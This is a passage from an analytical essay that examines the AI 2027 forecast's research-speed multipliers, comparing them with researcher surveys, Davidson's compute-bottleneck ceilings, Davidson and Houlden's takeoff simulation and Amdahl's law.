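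For the next step, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed friends who were current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The survey ran from November 2024 to March 2025 and asked how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as its best person rather than its median person. Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected an answer of about 4, but the median of the eight answers was 6.25. A real company already has some excellent researchers, so they assumed that raising everyone to the best person's level would give about half of this gain on a logarithmic scale, or a speedup of 2.5 times.

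These eight people had first-hand experience of frontier research, which makes their answers better evidence than the polls. But they were friends of the authors, and the question was hypothetical. A star researcher's ability is also hard to separate from the advantages that come with it, such as better colleagues and more compute, and the company would have no extra compute to give if everyone became a star.

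### Interviews with five researchers

The remaining estimate uses interviews that somebody else had conducted. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five current or former employees of leading AI companies answered questions in March 2024. The interviewer asked them to imagine that their company had 30 digital copies of every employee, each as able as the original and thinking 30 times as fast. Compute would keep growing at its recent rate, and the chips to run the copies would come on top. They estimated how long it would take to make the progress that would otherwise take 3, 10 or 30 years, though some chose other periods. They also estimated how much various improvements would speed up the experimental part of a project:

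| Researcher | Speedup of overall AI progress | Experiments without bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.5 to 2 | Less than removing bugs | More than removing bugs |
| 3 | 20 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 4 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 for 3 years' progress, about 3 for 10 years' | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 | Very large |
| 5 | 3 for 3 years' progress, 5 to 10 for 10 years' | 1.05 | 1.1 to 1.15 | 1.15 to 1.2 |

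Most of the five named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute, so more labor would not speed things up enormously. The five disagreed about whether better planning would help. One thought companies already used their chips close to optimally, especially in large experiments, while another expected large gains if AI workers avoided the communication problems of human organizations.

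Kokotajlo and Lifland summarized the overall speedups as a distribution centered on about 5, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 20. They doubled this because the question concerned all AI progress, about half of which comes from growing compute. They then multiplied by 2.5, as in the survey chain, because the AI researchers would all be as good as the company's best. The result was 24, with an interval of 5 to 112.

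The doubling is roughly right for the central answer. If half of progress comes from compute growing at its usual pace, a 5-fold overall speedup requires algorithmic progress to go 9 times as fast, close to the 10 that doubling gives. For the lowest answer, doubling gives a figure that is too high, since an overall speedup of 1.5 requires algorithmic progress to go only 2 times as fast, not 3.

Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 25 because the interviews and the survey chain gave similar results, which surprised them, but the agreement is weaker than it looks. Both calculations include the same 2.5 from the survey of eight. Before that step, the survey chain gives 21 and the interviews give 10 for the same imagined company, which has 30 copies of each employee working 30 times as fast. The survey chain then roughly halves its total to account for lost diversity, but the interview estimate does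 not, although its AIs are also copies of the best researchers. With the same cut, the interviews would give about 12.

A multiplier of 12 is still high, and it is well inside the stated intervals. The surveys suggest that frontier researchers expected a speedup of about 10 to 50 from this much labor. They don't show that those expectations are accurate, since none of these people had worked at such a company. Forethought also recruited its interviewees through professional networks, and warned that their views best represent researchers who expect fairly quick AI progress.

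The interviews also provide a check on estimates made by multiplying separate factors. When Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied each interviewee's factors, the average speedup was 14, almost three times the average of the direct answers. The gap comes from the optimists. Researcher 3's factors multiply to a speedup in the thousands, including a further factor of 10 to 100 for better use of staff and chips, but this researcher's overall answer was 20. Researcher 5's factors multiply to about 1.5, less than that person's overall answer. If multiplying factors had inflated the superhuman coder's multiplier by the average amount, the corrected value would be about 2.

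### Research taste and the last two multipliers

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect sharply diminishing returns beyond the superhuman researcher unless research taste improves, so the multipliers of 250 and 2,000 depend almost entirely on how much taste can improve and how much that would help.

They started from the same survey of eight respondents. The respondents attributed a factor of 3.25 to taste, out of the 6.25-fold gap between a company of median researchers and a company of the best ones. The superintelligent AI researcher is by definition two such gaps above the best human, which gives 3.25 × 3.25, or about 10.6. Kokotajlo and Lifland rounded this to 10 and multiplied it by 25 to get 250.

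Squaring the survey answer also magnifies any error in it. If the real gap in taste were 2, the multiplier would be 100 instead of 250, and if it were 5, the multiplier would be 625. The calculation assumes that the gap means the same thing above the human range as inside it, and that each further step above the best human brings as large a gain as the one before, without more chips.

AI 2027 estimated that reaching superintelligence would take 1.25 times as much improvement as the previous jump, again on a logarithmic scale. Becoming far better than the best AI researcher in the whole field, not just in one company, would take slightly less than another full jump. Becoming equally good at every other cognitive task would take about half a jump, since much of the skill would carry over. These parts add up to a little more than 1.25, so the figure is approximate. At a factor of 10 per jump,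 the gain would be 10^1.25, or about 18, which would raise the multiplier from 250 to roughly 4,400. AI 2027 reduced the 18 to 8 because returns to research should fall as the AIs improve, which gives 250 × 8 = 2,000. It includes no calculation for the size of that reduction.

Kokotajlo and Lifland give some argument for assuming that taste could rise so far. They point out that the median researcher at a frontier company is already excellent, probably with at least 3 times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide. Researchers keep getting better toward the top of the distribution, with no sign of a limit. A population of a thousand or a million Earths would presumably include someone perhaps 10 times better still, and possible minds vary much more than possible humans do. They guess that the best possible taste is at least 1,000 times better than that of the top humans.

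Researchers could plausibly be better than today's best, but it is harder to say how much progress better judgment can bring when experimental results are noisy and chips are limited. One of Forethought's interviewees thought that noise in experimental data limits how well anyone can choose experiments, and that many people are already good at it. Another thought that a few experiments have most of the value, so a company with abundant labor might find more of them. Kokotajlo and Lifland used these interviews to estimate the multiplier of 25, but they didn't account for the first interviewee's view in their estimates of 250 and 2,000.

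AI 2027 also depicts the multiplier reaching 1,000,000 by 2035. It says that little effort went into finding where the multiplier would level off, because the story would be much the same if it stopped at 1,000. A limit is hard to find partly because of how the multiplier is defined. If AIs discover something that humans never could have, the time humans would have needed is infinite, and so is the multiplier.

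### Turning human years into months

To forecast dates, Kokotajlo and Lifland also needed the time each gap would take without AI help. They considered four possibilities for the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher:

- The first superhuman coder can already do the whole research job, or nearly so (15%). No time is needed.
- It lacks only suitable training, which costs no more compute than the coder's did (25%). Human engineers would need about 2 years to build the training environments.
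- The training needs much more compute, for example because the AIs must practice running large projects, and better algorithms have to bring the cost down first (30%). This takes about 5 years.
- Research requires a scientific advance, such as a way to learn from much less data (30%). This also takes about 5 years.

AI 2027 left out the first case and approximated the rest with a median of 4 years and an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10 years. The probabilities and times are all judgments.

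The 19 years for the next gap come from a formula for diminishing returns. AI 2027 assumed that reaching an AI as good as the company's median researcher would take 10 years of research at the 2025 pace, and that matching the best one would take 5 more. That second step multiplies cumulative research by 1.5, from 10 years to 15. The superintelligent researcher is two more such steps up, so cumulative research has to grow to 15 × 1.5² = 33.75 years. Subtracting the 15 years already done leaves about 19.

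If the step from median to best took 10 years instead of 5, the same formula would give 60 years for the next gap. AI 2027's 80% interval for that gap is 2.3 to 380 years. For the last gap, with 1.5 jumps, the formula gives about 80 years at the central values, and the simulation gives a median of 95. The upper end of the interval for this last gap is a million years, which AI 2027 considers probably too high.

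Their r of about 4 also comes from this calculation, so it depends on the same eight answers and on the guess of 5 years. Growth by a factor of 1.5 is about 0.58 of a doubling, and they took the improvement from median to best as a factor of 5, or 2.3 doublings. Dividing 2.3 by 0.58 gives 4. With 10 years instead of 5, r would be 2.3, close to Davidson's 2022 guess. Counting only the 3.25-fold gap in taste would make r about 2.9.

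The last step is to convert human years into calendar time. The multiplier grows exponentially from one milestone's value to the next. If it rises by the same proportion with each equal share of the gap, then:

Calendar time = human-only time × (1/start − 1/end) / ln(end/start)

Here "start" and "end" are the multipliers at the two milestones. At the central values, the formula gives:

| Gap | Human-only time | Multiplier | Average speedup | Calendar time |
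|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 10 | 4.8 months |
| Superhuman researcher to superintelligent researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 64 | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 590 | 1.9 months |

These times match the simulation's medians, except that the simulation's first median is somewhat shorter because it includes a 15% chance that the first gap takes no time. The human-only times get much longer with each gap, but the multipliers rise even faster, so each gap takes less calendar time than the one before. If the multiplier were capped at 25, the last two gaps would take about four and a half years instead of less than six months.

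Professional forecasters from FutureSearch made their own estimates for the first two gaps. For the second, three of them expected human researchers to need 11.5 years, rather than the 19 in AI 2027, but expected the gap to take one year of calendar time rather than 0.3. Dividing the human research time by the calendar time gives a speedup of roughly 12, compared with 64 in the forecast. This comparison is crude because it uses summary figures from three people, but it suggests that they expected much smaller multipliers.

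The published range of dates does not account for uncertainty about the multipliers, which Kokotajlo and Lifland list among the things they did not have time to model. The simulation varies the human-only times but fixes the multipliers at 5, 25, 250 and 2,000. Varying the multipliers too would make the already very wide range wider. Kokotajlo and Lifland each chose some of the parameters instead of both estimating all of them, and they say the result is closer to Kokotajlo's view than to Lifland's.

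### The chips behind the forecast

The multipliers also depend on how many AI researchers a company can run. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the leading company has about 10 million H100-equivalents in 2027 and uses 5% of them to run AI researchers. That would be enough to run 200,000 copies at about 400 tokens (word fragments) per second each. They count these copies as the story's workforce of 50,000 sped-up experts, or about 30 for each human researcher they expect the company to have.

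In Dean's forecast, which supplies these figures, the leading company averages 7 million H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2027 and 15 million in the last. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million at the end of 2025. That is compatible with Dean's forecast, in which the leading company averages 1 million during 2025 and 4 million during 2026.

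Dean also worked out how a company could trade the number of copies against their speed. To produce each token, a chip has to read the AI's parameters from memory. If many copies share a chip, one read serves all of them, but each copy runs slowly. With 1,000 of the specialized chips that he expects in 2027, a company could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second. He assumes that companies choose something in between. Both the chip and the AI's size of 10 trillion parameters are projections, so the number of copies is uncertain, and how useful they would be is a separate question.

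By his figures, experiment compute per unit of labor would also fall about 15-fold between 2024 and early 2027, even though total experiment compute would grow about a hundredfold. In early 2027 the company uses 14% of its 7 million H100-equivalents for experiments, or about 980,000, compared with the 10,000 chips that he estimates OpenAI used in 2024. Its 50,000 agents, working at 30 times human speed, supply as much labor as 1.5 million people, which leaves about 0.65 of a chip per person's worth of labor. In 2024 there were about 10 chips per person, if OpenAI had roughly 1,000 employees, as Dean assumes in a rough check.

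The growth in compute that Dean expects later in 2027 would shorten Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, which leaves it out.

### The reply to the compute objection

In a short section near the end of their forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland answer the view that compute is the dominant driver of AI progress. They divide it into several possible claims: that training compute matters far more than algorithms, that experiment compute matters far more than the number and quality of researchers, that algorithmic progress consists mostly of adapting to larger amounts of compute, or that algorithms will be so close to their limits by the time AI automates research that only more compute would help.

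AI 2027 accepts that compute is important but argues that researchers matter a great deal too. It cites the survey of eight people, which put the gap between the best and the median researchers at roughly 6-fold on the same compute budget. It also notes that AI companies pay their best researchers very highly, and that AIs keep getting better for a fixed amount of compute. AIs would also have advantages that human organizations lack, such as the ability to copy themselves.

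High pay suggests that companies think individual researchers make a large difference, even when those companies have already spent heavily on chips. It is weaker evidence about what adding ever more researchers would achieve, because a star researcher may be paid so much partly to decide how to use an enormous compute budget. The improvement at fixed cost shows that algorithms matter, but experiment compute was growing quickly at the time, so it doesn't show what researchers could have done without the extra chips.

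Alexander gave a shorter version of the same reply in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He argued that smarter researchers can use compute more efficiently, and that about half of AI scaling since 2020 has come from algorithmic progress. This argument has the same weakness, since the people who made that progress had more chips to experiment with every year.

Kokotajlo and Lifland are more persuasive about the limits of algorithms. AIs may still learn less efficiently than humans when they take over research, and the human brain has known inefficiencies, so there is probably a lot of room for improvement. They consider *GATE*'s default limit of a 10,000-fold gain far too low. Davidson's model allowed a trillion-fold gain by default. But a higher limit on algorithmic gains would not relieve a shortage of chips.

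Erdil and Barnett argue that r is near or below 1 after accounting for experiment compute and data, or will soon fall there. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply with a higher estimate of r because they give more weight to entirely new abilities. For example, they say Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and still lose to the best computer programs. Davidson had doubled his estimate of r to allow for such gains, but they think he should have raised it more. They agree that dependence on experiments lowers r. They don't calculate by how much, but they expect r to stay well above 1.

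## What a ceiling would do to the multipliers (April to August 2025)

Forethought published Tom Davidson's note on compute bottlenecks on April 4, 2025, a day after *AI 2027* came out. Davidson, who had built the compute-centric takeoff model of 2023, was replying to Erdil and Barnett's argument from manufacturing. The ceilings he calculated also apply to the *AI 2027* multipliers, because both compare the pace of research with what human researchers would achieve on the same chips.

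### Which multipliers fit under which ceiling

Davidson gives compute and labor equal weight (a = 0.5), because AI companies seem to be short of both. The ceiling then depends only on rho. The table sets his ceilings against the four multipliers of 5, 25, 250 and 2,000:

| Rho | Elasticity (sigma) | Highest possible research speed (today = 1) | AI 2027 multipliers below the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
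| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | None |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | None |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 | 5 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 5 and 25 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 | 5 and 25 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 5, 25 and 250 |
| 0 | 1 | No ceiling | All four |

Davidson had heard that economists' estimates of rho run from −1.2 to −0.15. No value in that range allows a multiplier of 250, and a multiplier of 2,000 requires a rho closer to zero than about −0.09.

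Adding labor also speeds up research less and less well before research speed reaches the ceiling. AI 2027's superhuman AI researchers supply about 900 times as much labor as the humans they replace, since there are 30 times as many of them and each works 30 times as fast. With a rho of −0.2 and equal weights, that much labor makes research only about 10 times as fast. Making research 25 times as fast, which is still below the ceiling of 32, would take around 3 million times as much labor as the company's human staff supplied.

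### A ceiling fitted to AI 2027's own assumption

Equal weights are only a rough guess, and Kokotajlo and Lifland made an assumption that can replace them: researchers with a tenth of their compute would work at 40% of their current speed. Neither they nor Davidson fitted the formula with a ceiling to this assumption, but the arithmetic is short. Setting K = 0.1, L = 1 and Y = 0.4 gives the weight of compute for any chosen rho:

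a = (0.4^rho − 1) / (0.1^rho − 1)

With rho = −0.2, this is 0.201 / 0.585, or 0.34. The ceiling is then 0.34 to the power −5, about 208. The same steps for three values of rho give:

| | Rho = 0 | Rho = −0.2 | Rho = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of compute | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Speed with 30 times the labor | 7.7 | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| Speed with 900 times the labor | 60 | 28 | 15 |
| Speed with 1,000,000 times the labor | 4,100 | 118 | 21 |
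| Ceiling | None | 208 | 22 |

All three versions are consistent with AI 2027's assumption about a tenth of the compute, and they give nearly the same result when everyone works 30 times faster. AI 2027 used 7 for that step, which is compatible with all three. So even a fairly low ceiling would not rule out the early multipliers, though there are other reasons to doubt them. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the successor to the April forecast, assumes smaller speedups before full automation. At a million times the labor, however, the three versions differ by a factor of almost 200.

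When Kokotajlo and Lifland extended their assumption from a tenth of the compute to a thirtieth, they mistakenly put research speed at 22%, where a power law gives 26%. An exact 22% fits a rho of about −0.35 and a ceiling of about 30. If the figure was rounded from something between 21.5% and 22.5%, the ceiling could be anywhere from about 22 to 45. A poll of six people can't measure research speed to within half a percentage point, so their data can't locate the ceiling.

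The effect on dates could still be large. Suppose research can never go more than 22 times as fast as it would with humans alone. The 19 years of human work between the superhuman researcher and the superintelligent one would then take at least 0.86 years, compared with 0.3 in the forecast. The 95 years from there to superintelligence would take at least 4.3 years, compared with 0.16. Unless the company got more chips, superintelligence would arrive in late 2032 at the earliest, instead of the forecast's median of April 2028. The company probably would get more chips over five years, and the ceiling rises in proportion to compute.

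With the milder ceiling of 208, the first of these gaps would take about as long as in the forecast. The second would take at least five and a half months instead of two. That delay would do little to refute a story about the late 2020s.

The human-only medians are very uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% intervals start at 2.3 years for one gap and 2.4 years for the other. At 22 times human speed, each would take less than six weeks, so even a low ceiling does not guarantee a slow takeoff. The intervals end at 380 years and a million years, which would take about 17 years and 45,000 years at the same speed.

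### Numbers from other industries

Davidson doubts that rho is as low for AI research as the economic estimates. One reason is that economists often have to infer rho from data in which labor per unit of capital varies only about twofold. He calls extrapolating from such data to an intelligence explosion "truly heroic".

Even under the formula, data that span only a twofold range reveal little about rho. With equal weights, doubling the labor multiplies output by 1.41 when rho is 0 and by 1.38 when it is −0.4. An economist would have to tell these apart despite errors in the data and everything else that changed in the meantime. This is a good reason to distrust the estimates, but it doesn't suggest that the true rho is higher. The real curve for AI research could also flatten sooner than the formula predicts.

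Davidson's next argument does support a higher rho. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, and a Cobb-Douglas function, which has no ceiling, describes long-run economic growth well. He borrows the economist Charles Jones's explanation that, over the years, companies find production methods that suit a new mix of people and machines. Davidson thinks that an AI company flooded with fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganize like this in days or weeks.

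The AIs could probably rewrite their code and procedures that fast. But part of the reorganization would be finding new research methods that need less compute, and the AIs would have to check whether those methods give the right answers. The natural check is to compare the methods' predictions with the results of large training runs, which need the scarce chips. The reorganization would then go faster than in a factory, but perhaps not by as much as the AIs think.

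Davidson also imagines infinitely many AIs replacing the chips by doing a neural network's calculations in their heads. He admits this isn't feasible, but the thought experiment shows that labor can replace compute in principle, so a negative rho can't be right in the absolute limit. In practice the AIs run on chips too, and they would use vastly more compute thinking through each multiplication in a training run than the run itself would use.

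Davidson's remaining objection is that the data track the number of workers but not the effect of making them smarter or faster. The formula can handle speed fairly easily, since a researcher who works 30 times faster supplies 30 times as much labor and avoids some of the duplication that 30 colleagues would cause, but intelligence is harder to include. Davidson cites Kokotajlo and Lifland's forthcoming survey of eight researchers, concludes that compute limits research less when workers get smarter than when they get more numerous, and raises his estimate of rho. Because both forecasts rely on the same eight responses here, their agreement on this point adds little evidence.

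Estimating the elasticity from AI companies' own data would avoid most of these problems, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) attempted this a few months later.

### What counts as compute

Forethought's note also questions whether compute is the right thing to hold fixed, since chips matter for the experiments they run. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on AIs of a given capability. Research labor and the number of experiments would then both grow during an intelligence explosion.

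In the formula, this makes K rise along with L, and the ceiling rises in proportion to K. With equal weights and a rho of −0.4, a tenfold gain in efficiency would raise the ceiling from about 6 to about 57 times today's pace. If the number of experiments kept up with software efficiency indefinitely, research would have no permanent ceiling, and whether progress accelerated would again depend on how fast ideas get harder to find.

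Davidson notes that a skeptic could reply that experiments at a fixed level of capability soon stop being informative. Researchers would then need near-frontier experiments, for example ones that each use 1% of the company's compute. The company could run only 100 of those at a time, however efficient its algorithms became, because a better algorithm would make the model in each experiment more capable without reducing the compute the experiment uses.

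He answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use smaller and smaller fractions of the company's compute. He also points out that over the previous ten years, the largest training runs had grown much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments than before. If such experiments were the bottleneck, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed down, and it hadn't.

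The historical argument is weaker than it sounds because many more researchers joined the field over the same ten years, and their work may have made up for the missing experiments. The worldwide number of experiments may also be the wrong measure. A company that raises its spending on a model from $1 million to $100 million can still put half of its training compute into 500 experiments, each using a thousandth of the total. The relevant number for that company is how many near-frontier experiments it can run itself, and Davidson was not confident about how that number had changed. Other researchers later tried to test directly whether small experiments are good enough.

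History is evidence against a simpler version of the ceiling. A commenter on Forethought's note pointed out that the compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude, or 100 million times, in the 13 years since the image-recognition network AlexNet. Human labor on frontier AI had grown by perhaps three or four orders of magnitude, or about two after discounts for quality and parallel work. The formula is symmetric in its two inputs, so a low rho also limits what extra compute can do without extra labor. With rho at −0.4 and equal weights, that limit is again a factor of 6. Because compute had grown so much faster than labor, more chips should have become nearly worthless under this formula, and companies should have been spending a smaller share of their budgets on chips as they got cheaper, but companies were buying as many as they could.

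Davidson accepted this as further evidence for a rho above −0.2 if K stands for total compute. He thought it was weaker evidence if K stands for the number of near-frontier experiments, which had changed much less. As a company's training runs grow, it needs more chips to run the same number of these experiments. The skeptic therefore has a better case with this definition of K than with the one Erdil and Barnett took from manufacturing, where K is the stock of equipment.

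### Are low ceilings plausible?

Another way to judge a value of rho is to ask whether the ceiling it implies is plausible. Davidson imagines adding trillions of maximally superintelligent researchers to today's AI companies and asks how much faster algorithms would improve. He finds a limit below 10x implausible and a limit below 30x somewhat implausible. With equal weights, those judgments rule out values of rho below −0.3 and cast doubt on values below −0.2. Nearly all of the economic estimates are below −0.2.

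His reasons come from conversations with AI researchers and from a list of possible savings much like the one in AI 2027. He contrasts AI research with a washing machine factory, where optimizing every step would gain much less and there is no equivalent of testing an idea on a small model.

The comparison supports the claim that manufacturing is a poor guide, but the limits of 10 and 30 are intuitions about the quantity in dispute. Kokotajlo and Lifland's list produced the multiplier of 417, which they rejected as too high. Davidson himself says that a skeptic could reasonably accept and defend a low limit.

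Davidson's inference from the ceilings to rho also depends on the equal weights. Greenblatt's estimates and AI 2027's assumption both suggest that compute has a weight of 0.3 to 0.4. At 0.3, a ceiling of 10 corresponds to a rho of about −0.52, and the manufacturing elasticity of 0.7 gives a ceiling of about 17. That is above Davidson's threshold of 10, although his weaker doubt about ceilings below 30 still applies. So someone can agree with Davidson that a ceiling below 10 is absurd and still accept a rho that would rule out multipliers of 25 and above.

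Davidson's last reply is that the formula assumes the scarcest input limits the speed of research, whereas AI companies may have several routes to superintelligence and need only one to work. They might extrapolate from small experiments, design much better experiments, build more elaborate software around existing models, or have AIs generate training data for their successors. The objection holds only if compute limits every route.

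The skeptic therefore has a lot to prove, but some of the routes need a lot of compute themselves. In Dean's forecast for *AI 2027*, generating training data takes 22% of the leading company's compute at the end of 2027, more than the training runs do. Software built around a model needs few chips to develop, but it may bring only a one-time gain. The company needs a route that keeps requiring little compute over several orders of magnitude of improvement, and nobody had shown that one exists.

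### Where research taste belongs

Even a low ceiling would not necessarily rule out AI 2027's multipliers of 250 and 2,000 if research taste is a multiplier rather than part of labor, where Davidson puts it. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that if AIs can pick experiments that are N times as valuable, progress goes N times as fast, whatever happens in the rest of the research process. With T for taste, the two views are:

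Taste as labor: Y = [a K^rho + (1 − a) (T × L)^rho]^(1/rho)

Taste as a multiplier: Y = T × [a K^rho + (1 − a) L^rho]^(1/rho)

In the fitted formula with a rho of −0.4, the superhuman researchers' 900-fold labor brings research to 15 times its current speed. AI 2027's superintelligent researcher then adds two of the 3.25-fold gaps in taste from the survey of eight. If taste is a multiplier, this raises research to about 158 times its current speed.

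If taste is a form of labor, a 3.25-fold speedup today would take about 6.7 times as much labor, so two gaps are worth about 44 times as much. By then the company is so short of compute that this raises the speed only from 15 to about 20. Both calculations reproduce the survey answer exactly for today's companies, so the survey can't show which one is right.

Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a commentary on *AI 2027*, uses a 2,500-fold speedup to illustrate what the multiplier view allows. The speedup could come from choosing experiments 10 times better, learning 5 times as much from each, and savings such as avoiding bugs. The first two multiply to 50, so the savings would have to supply another factor of 50. The calculation requires no extra chips, and no step makes the next one less effective.

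Treating taste as a multiplier is reasonable, at least at first. Suppose that 1 experiment in 100 leads to a useful improvement. A researcher who could recognize 90 of the 99 failures in advance would make ten times as much progress with the same chips. Second Thoughts describes the choice of experiments at the big AI companies as still very hit-and-miss, which leaves room for such gains.

But those gains end once every experiment succeeds. After that, better taste can help only by finding experiments with larger payoffs, and it isn't clear how many of those exist. Researchers also learn which ideas work at large scale by seeing the results of large experiments, and AIs may need the same feedback to develop much better taste than the best humans. In that case, improving taste would itself require compute. The multiplier view therefore seems more convincing for the first tenfold improvement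 in taste than for the hundredfold or thousandfold improvements that the later part of *AI 2027* assumes.

Davidson takes a position between the two. He treats better thinking as a reason to expect a higher rho, which raises the ceiling, but in his view better taste can't raise it indefinitely.

### Davidson's estimate

He concludes that rho is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He expects compute to matter little in the early stages of an explosion, when AIs supply 10 to 1,000 times as much labor as humans did, and to matter a lot once they supply at least 100,000 times as much.

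This understates the early difference. With equal weights and 1,000 times the labor, research goes 10 times as fast at a rho of −0.2 and 32 times as fast at a rho of 0. AI 2027's multiplier for the superhuman researcher is 25, well above the first figure but below the second. With 100,000 times the labor, research goes 20 times as fast at a rho of −0.2 and 316 times as fast at a rho of 0.

Davidson also gave an estimate, which he called very tentative, of a 10% to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks. He defined this as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in under a year with no new hardware. Effective compute had been growing about tenfold a year, with roughly half of that growth (on a logarithmic scale) coming from software. At software's recent rate, a 100,000-fold gain would take about ten years. Achieving it in under a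 year would require research to average at least ten times its recent pace, which would be possible under a ceiling of 32 but not under a ceiling of 6.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Four months later, Davidson and Houlden (2025) used a simulation to turn this kind of reasoning into a forecast in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Their premise is much like AI 2027's. An AI company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, and its compute stays constant from then on. However, these AIs match the company's average researcher, while AI 2027's superhuman AI researchers match its best.

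For the initial speedup, Davidson and Houlden took estimates of 10 and 28 from Forethought's interviews and 21 from AI 2027's survey chain. They also used a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights and a discount for parallel work:

- Thirty times as many researchers make research 30^0.3, or 2.8, times as fast.
- Thirty times the thinking speed makes it 30^0.5, or 5.5, times as fast.
- Together they make it about 15 times as fast.

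They then chose a median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32. They set the median below all of those results because earlier, less capable AIs would already have made the easiest improvements.

Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research, r. Davidson and Houlden began with Epoch's figure for computer vision and adjusted it step by step:

| Consideration | Estimate of r |
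|---|---|
| Epoch's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AIs smarter | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training run add further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger hardware for which to invent new algorithms | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The estimate is 4, the value AI 2027's forecast implies, before two adjustments for fixed compute cut it by more than half. The first adjustment is a judgment, and the second rests on some data, since OpenAI had measured slower progress than Epoch when it held the capability level fixed. The resulting estimate ranges from 0.4 to 3.6 and gives about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at all after the initial jump.

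The simulation also limits how good software can become. Davidson and Houlden put that limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the starting point, which equals 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates. As software improves, r falls steadily and reaches zero at the limit. Random draws from all these ranges gave the following probabilities:

| Overall AI progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
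|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

Overall progress normally comes from both software and growing compute, so software alone has to make six years' worth of its own recent progress to match three years of overall progress. Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which AIs have to use some of their gains to shorten training runs, which barely changed the results. When the speedup built up gradually over five years, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32%, partly because they assumed higher returns and more room for improvement in that version. They conclude that AI progress over a year could easily be 3 times as fast as before and might be 10 times as fast, but not 30 times without a major paradigm change.

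Although these speedups look tiny next to 250 and 2,000, AI 2027's forecast is aggressive but not absurd by Davidson and Houlden's standards. They roughly convert its median forecast to about ten years of overall progress in 13 months, and they put the chance of a faster explosion at about 20%.

Much of the gap between the headline numbers comes from measuring speedup against different baselines. Davidson and Houlden compare the pace of research with its pace in 2020 to 2024, while AI 2027 compares it with how fast humans would solve the same later and harder problems. Neither publication converts one measure into the other, but Davidson and Houlden's equations make it possible. With their median values, software doubles about 26 times in the first year, compared with 4 times in a normal year, and its pace never exceeds about 9 times the recent one. Over the same year, growth in AI labor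 raises the multiplier, as AI 2027 defines it, from 8 to 8 × 2^(0.3 × 26), or about 1,800.

So a forecast of roughly three years' progress in one year can include a multiplier close to AI 2027's 2,000, because the remaining improvements have become extremely hard for humans to find. But this result depends on Davidson and Houlden's assumption that the elasticity is exactly 1, which they call important. If compute capped the multiplier at 32, the ceiling corresponding to the low end of Davidson's range for rho, the same median run would produce about 16 doublings in the year instead of 26, or about two years of overall progress instead of slightly more than three.

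## Amdahl's law and the slow-company comparison (April to June 2025)

Programmers have a rule of their own about ceilings, and it needs no estimates from factories. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can use them. If a tenth of the work can't go any faster, the whole job can go at most ten times as fast, even if the other nine-tenths takes no time at all. When a share f of the work keeps its old speed and the rest goes s times as fast:

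Overall speedup = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / s)

If f is 10%, making the rest of the work 30 times as fast gives an overall speedup of 7.7, and making it 1,000 times as fast gives 9.9. AI 2027's later multipliers require a smaller f. For a multiplier of 25, no more than 4% of the original work can keep its old speed. For 2,000, the limit is 0.05%, or one hour in a 2,000-hour working year.

Amdahl's law is also a special case of the production function with a ceiling. The two formulas are identical when rho is −1, f is the weight of compute and s is the amount of labor. A rho of −1 is close to the pessimistic end of the economists' estimates, because under Amdahl's law every project keeps the same steps in the same amounts, however fast some of them become.

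### Newman's essay

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes the blog Second Thoughts, argued that speedups of more than 1,000-fold are possible only if nearly every detail of AI development gets faster. Besides designing and analyzing experiments, companies clean data, write evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety. Fields such as law or business planning may each need their own experts to produce training data and grade the results. If nobody can reliably tell whether a model has improved at a subjective task, faster work on everything else won't do much for that task. Newman added that in practice Amdahl's law often starts to matter when engineers try to make a system just twice as fast.

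Newman's examples leave out waiting for experiments to run, the clearest case of a step that is hard to speed up. Kokotajlo and Lifland mention this wait when they explain why coding 100 times faster would speed up research much less than 100 times. By Amdahl's law alone, coding would have to take up about 81% of a project's time for a 100-fold coding speedup to produce their multiplier of 5. They get to 5 by assuming the company would also change its projects, for example by running smaller experiments.

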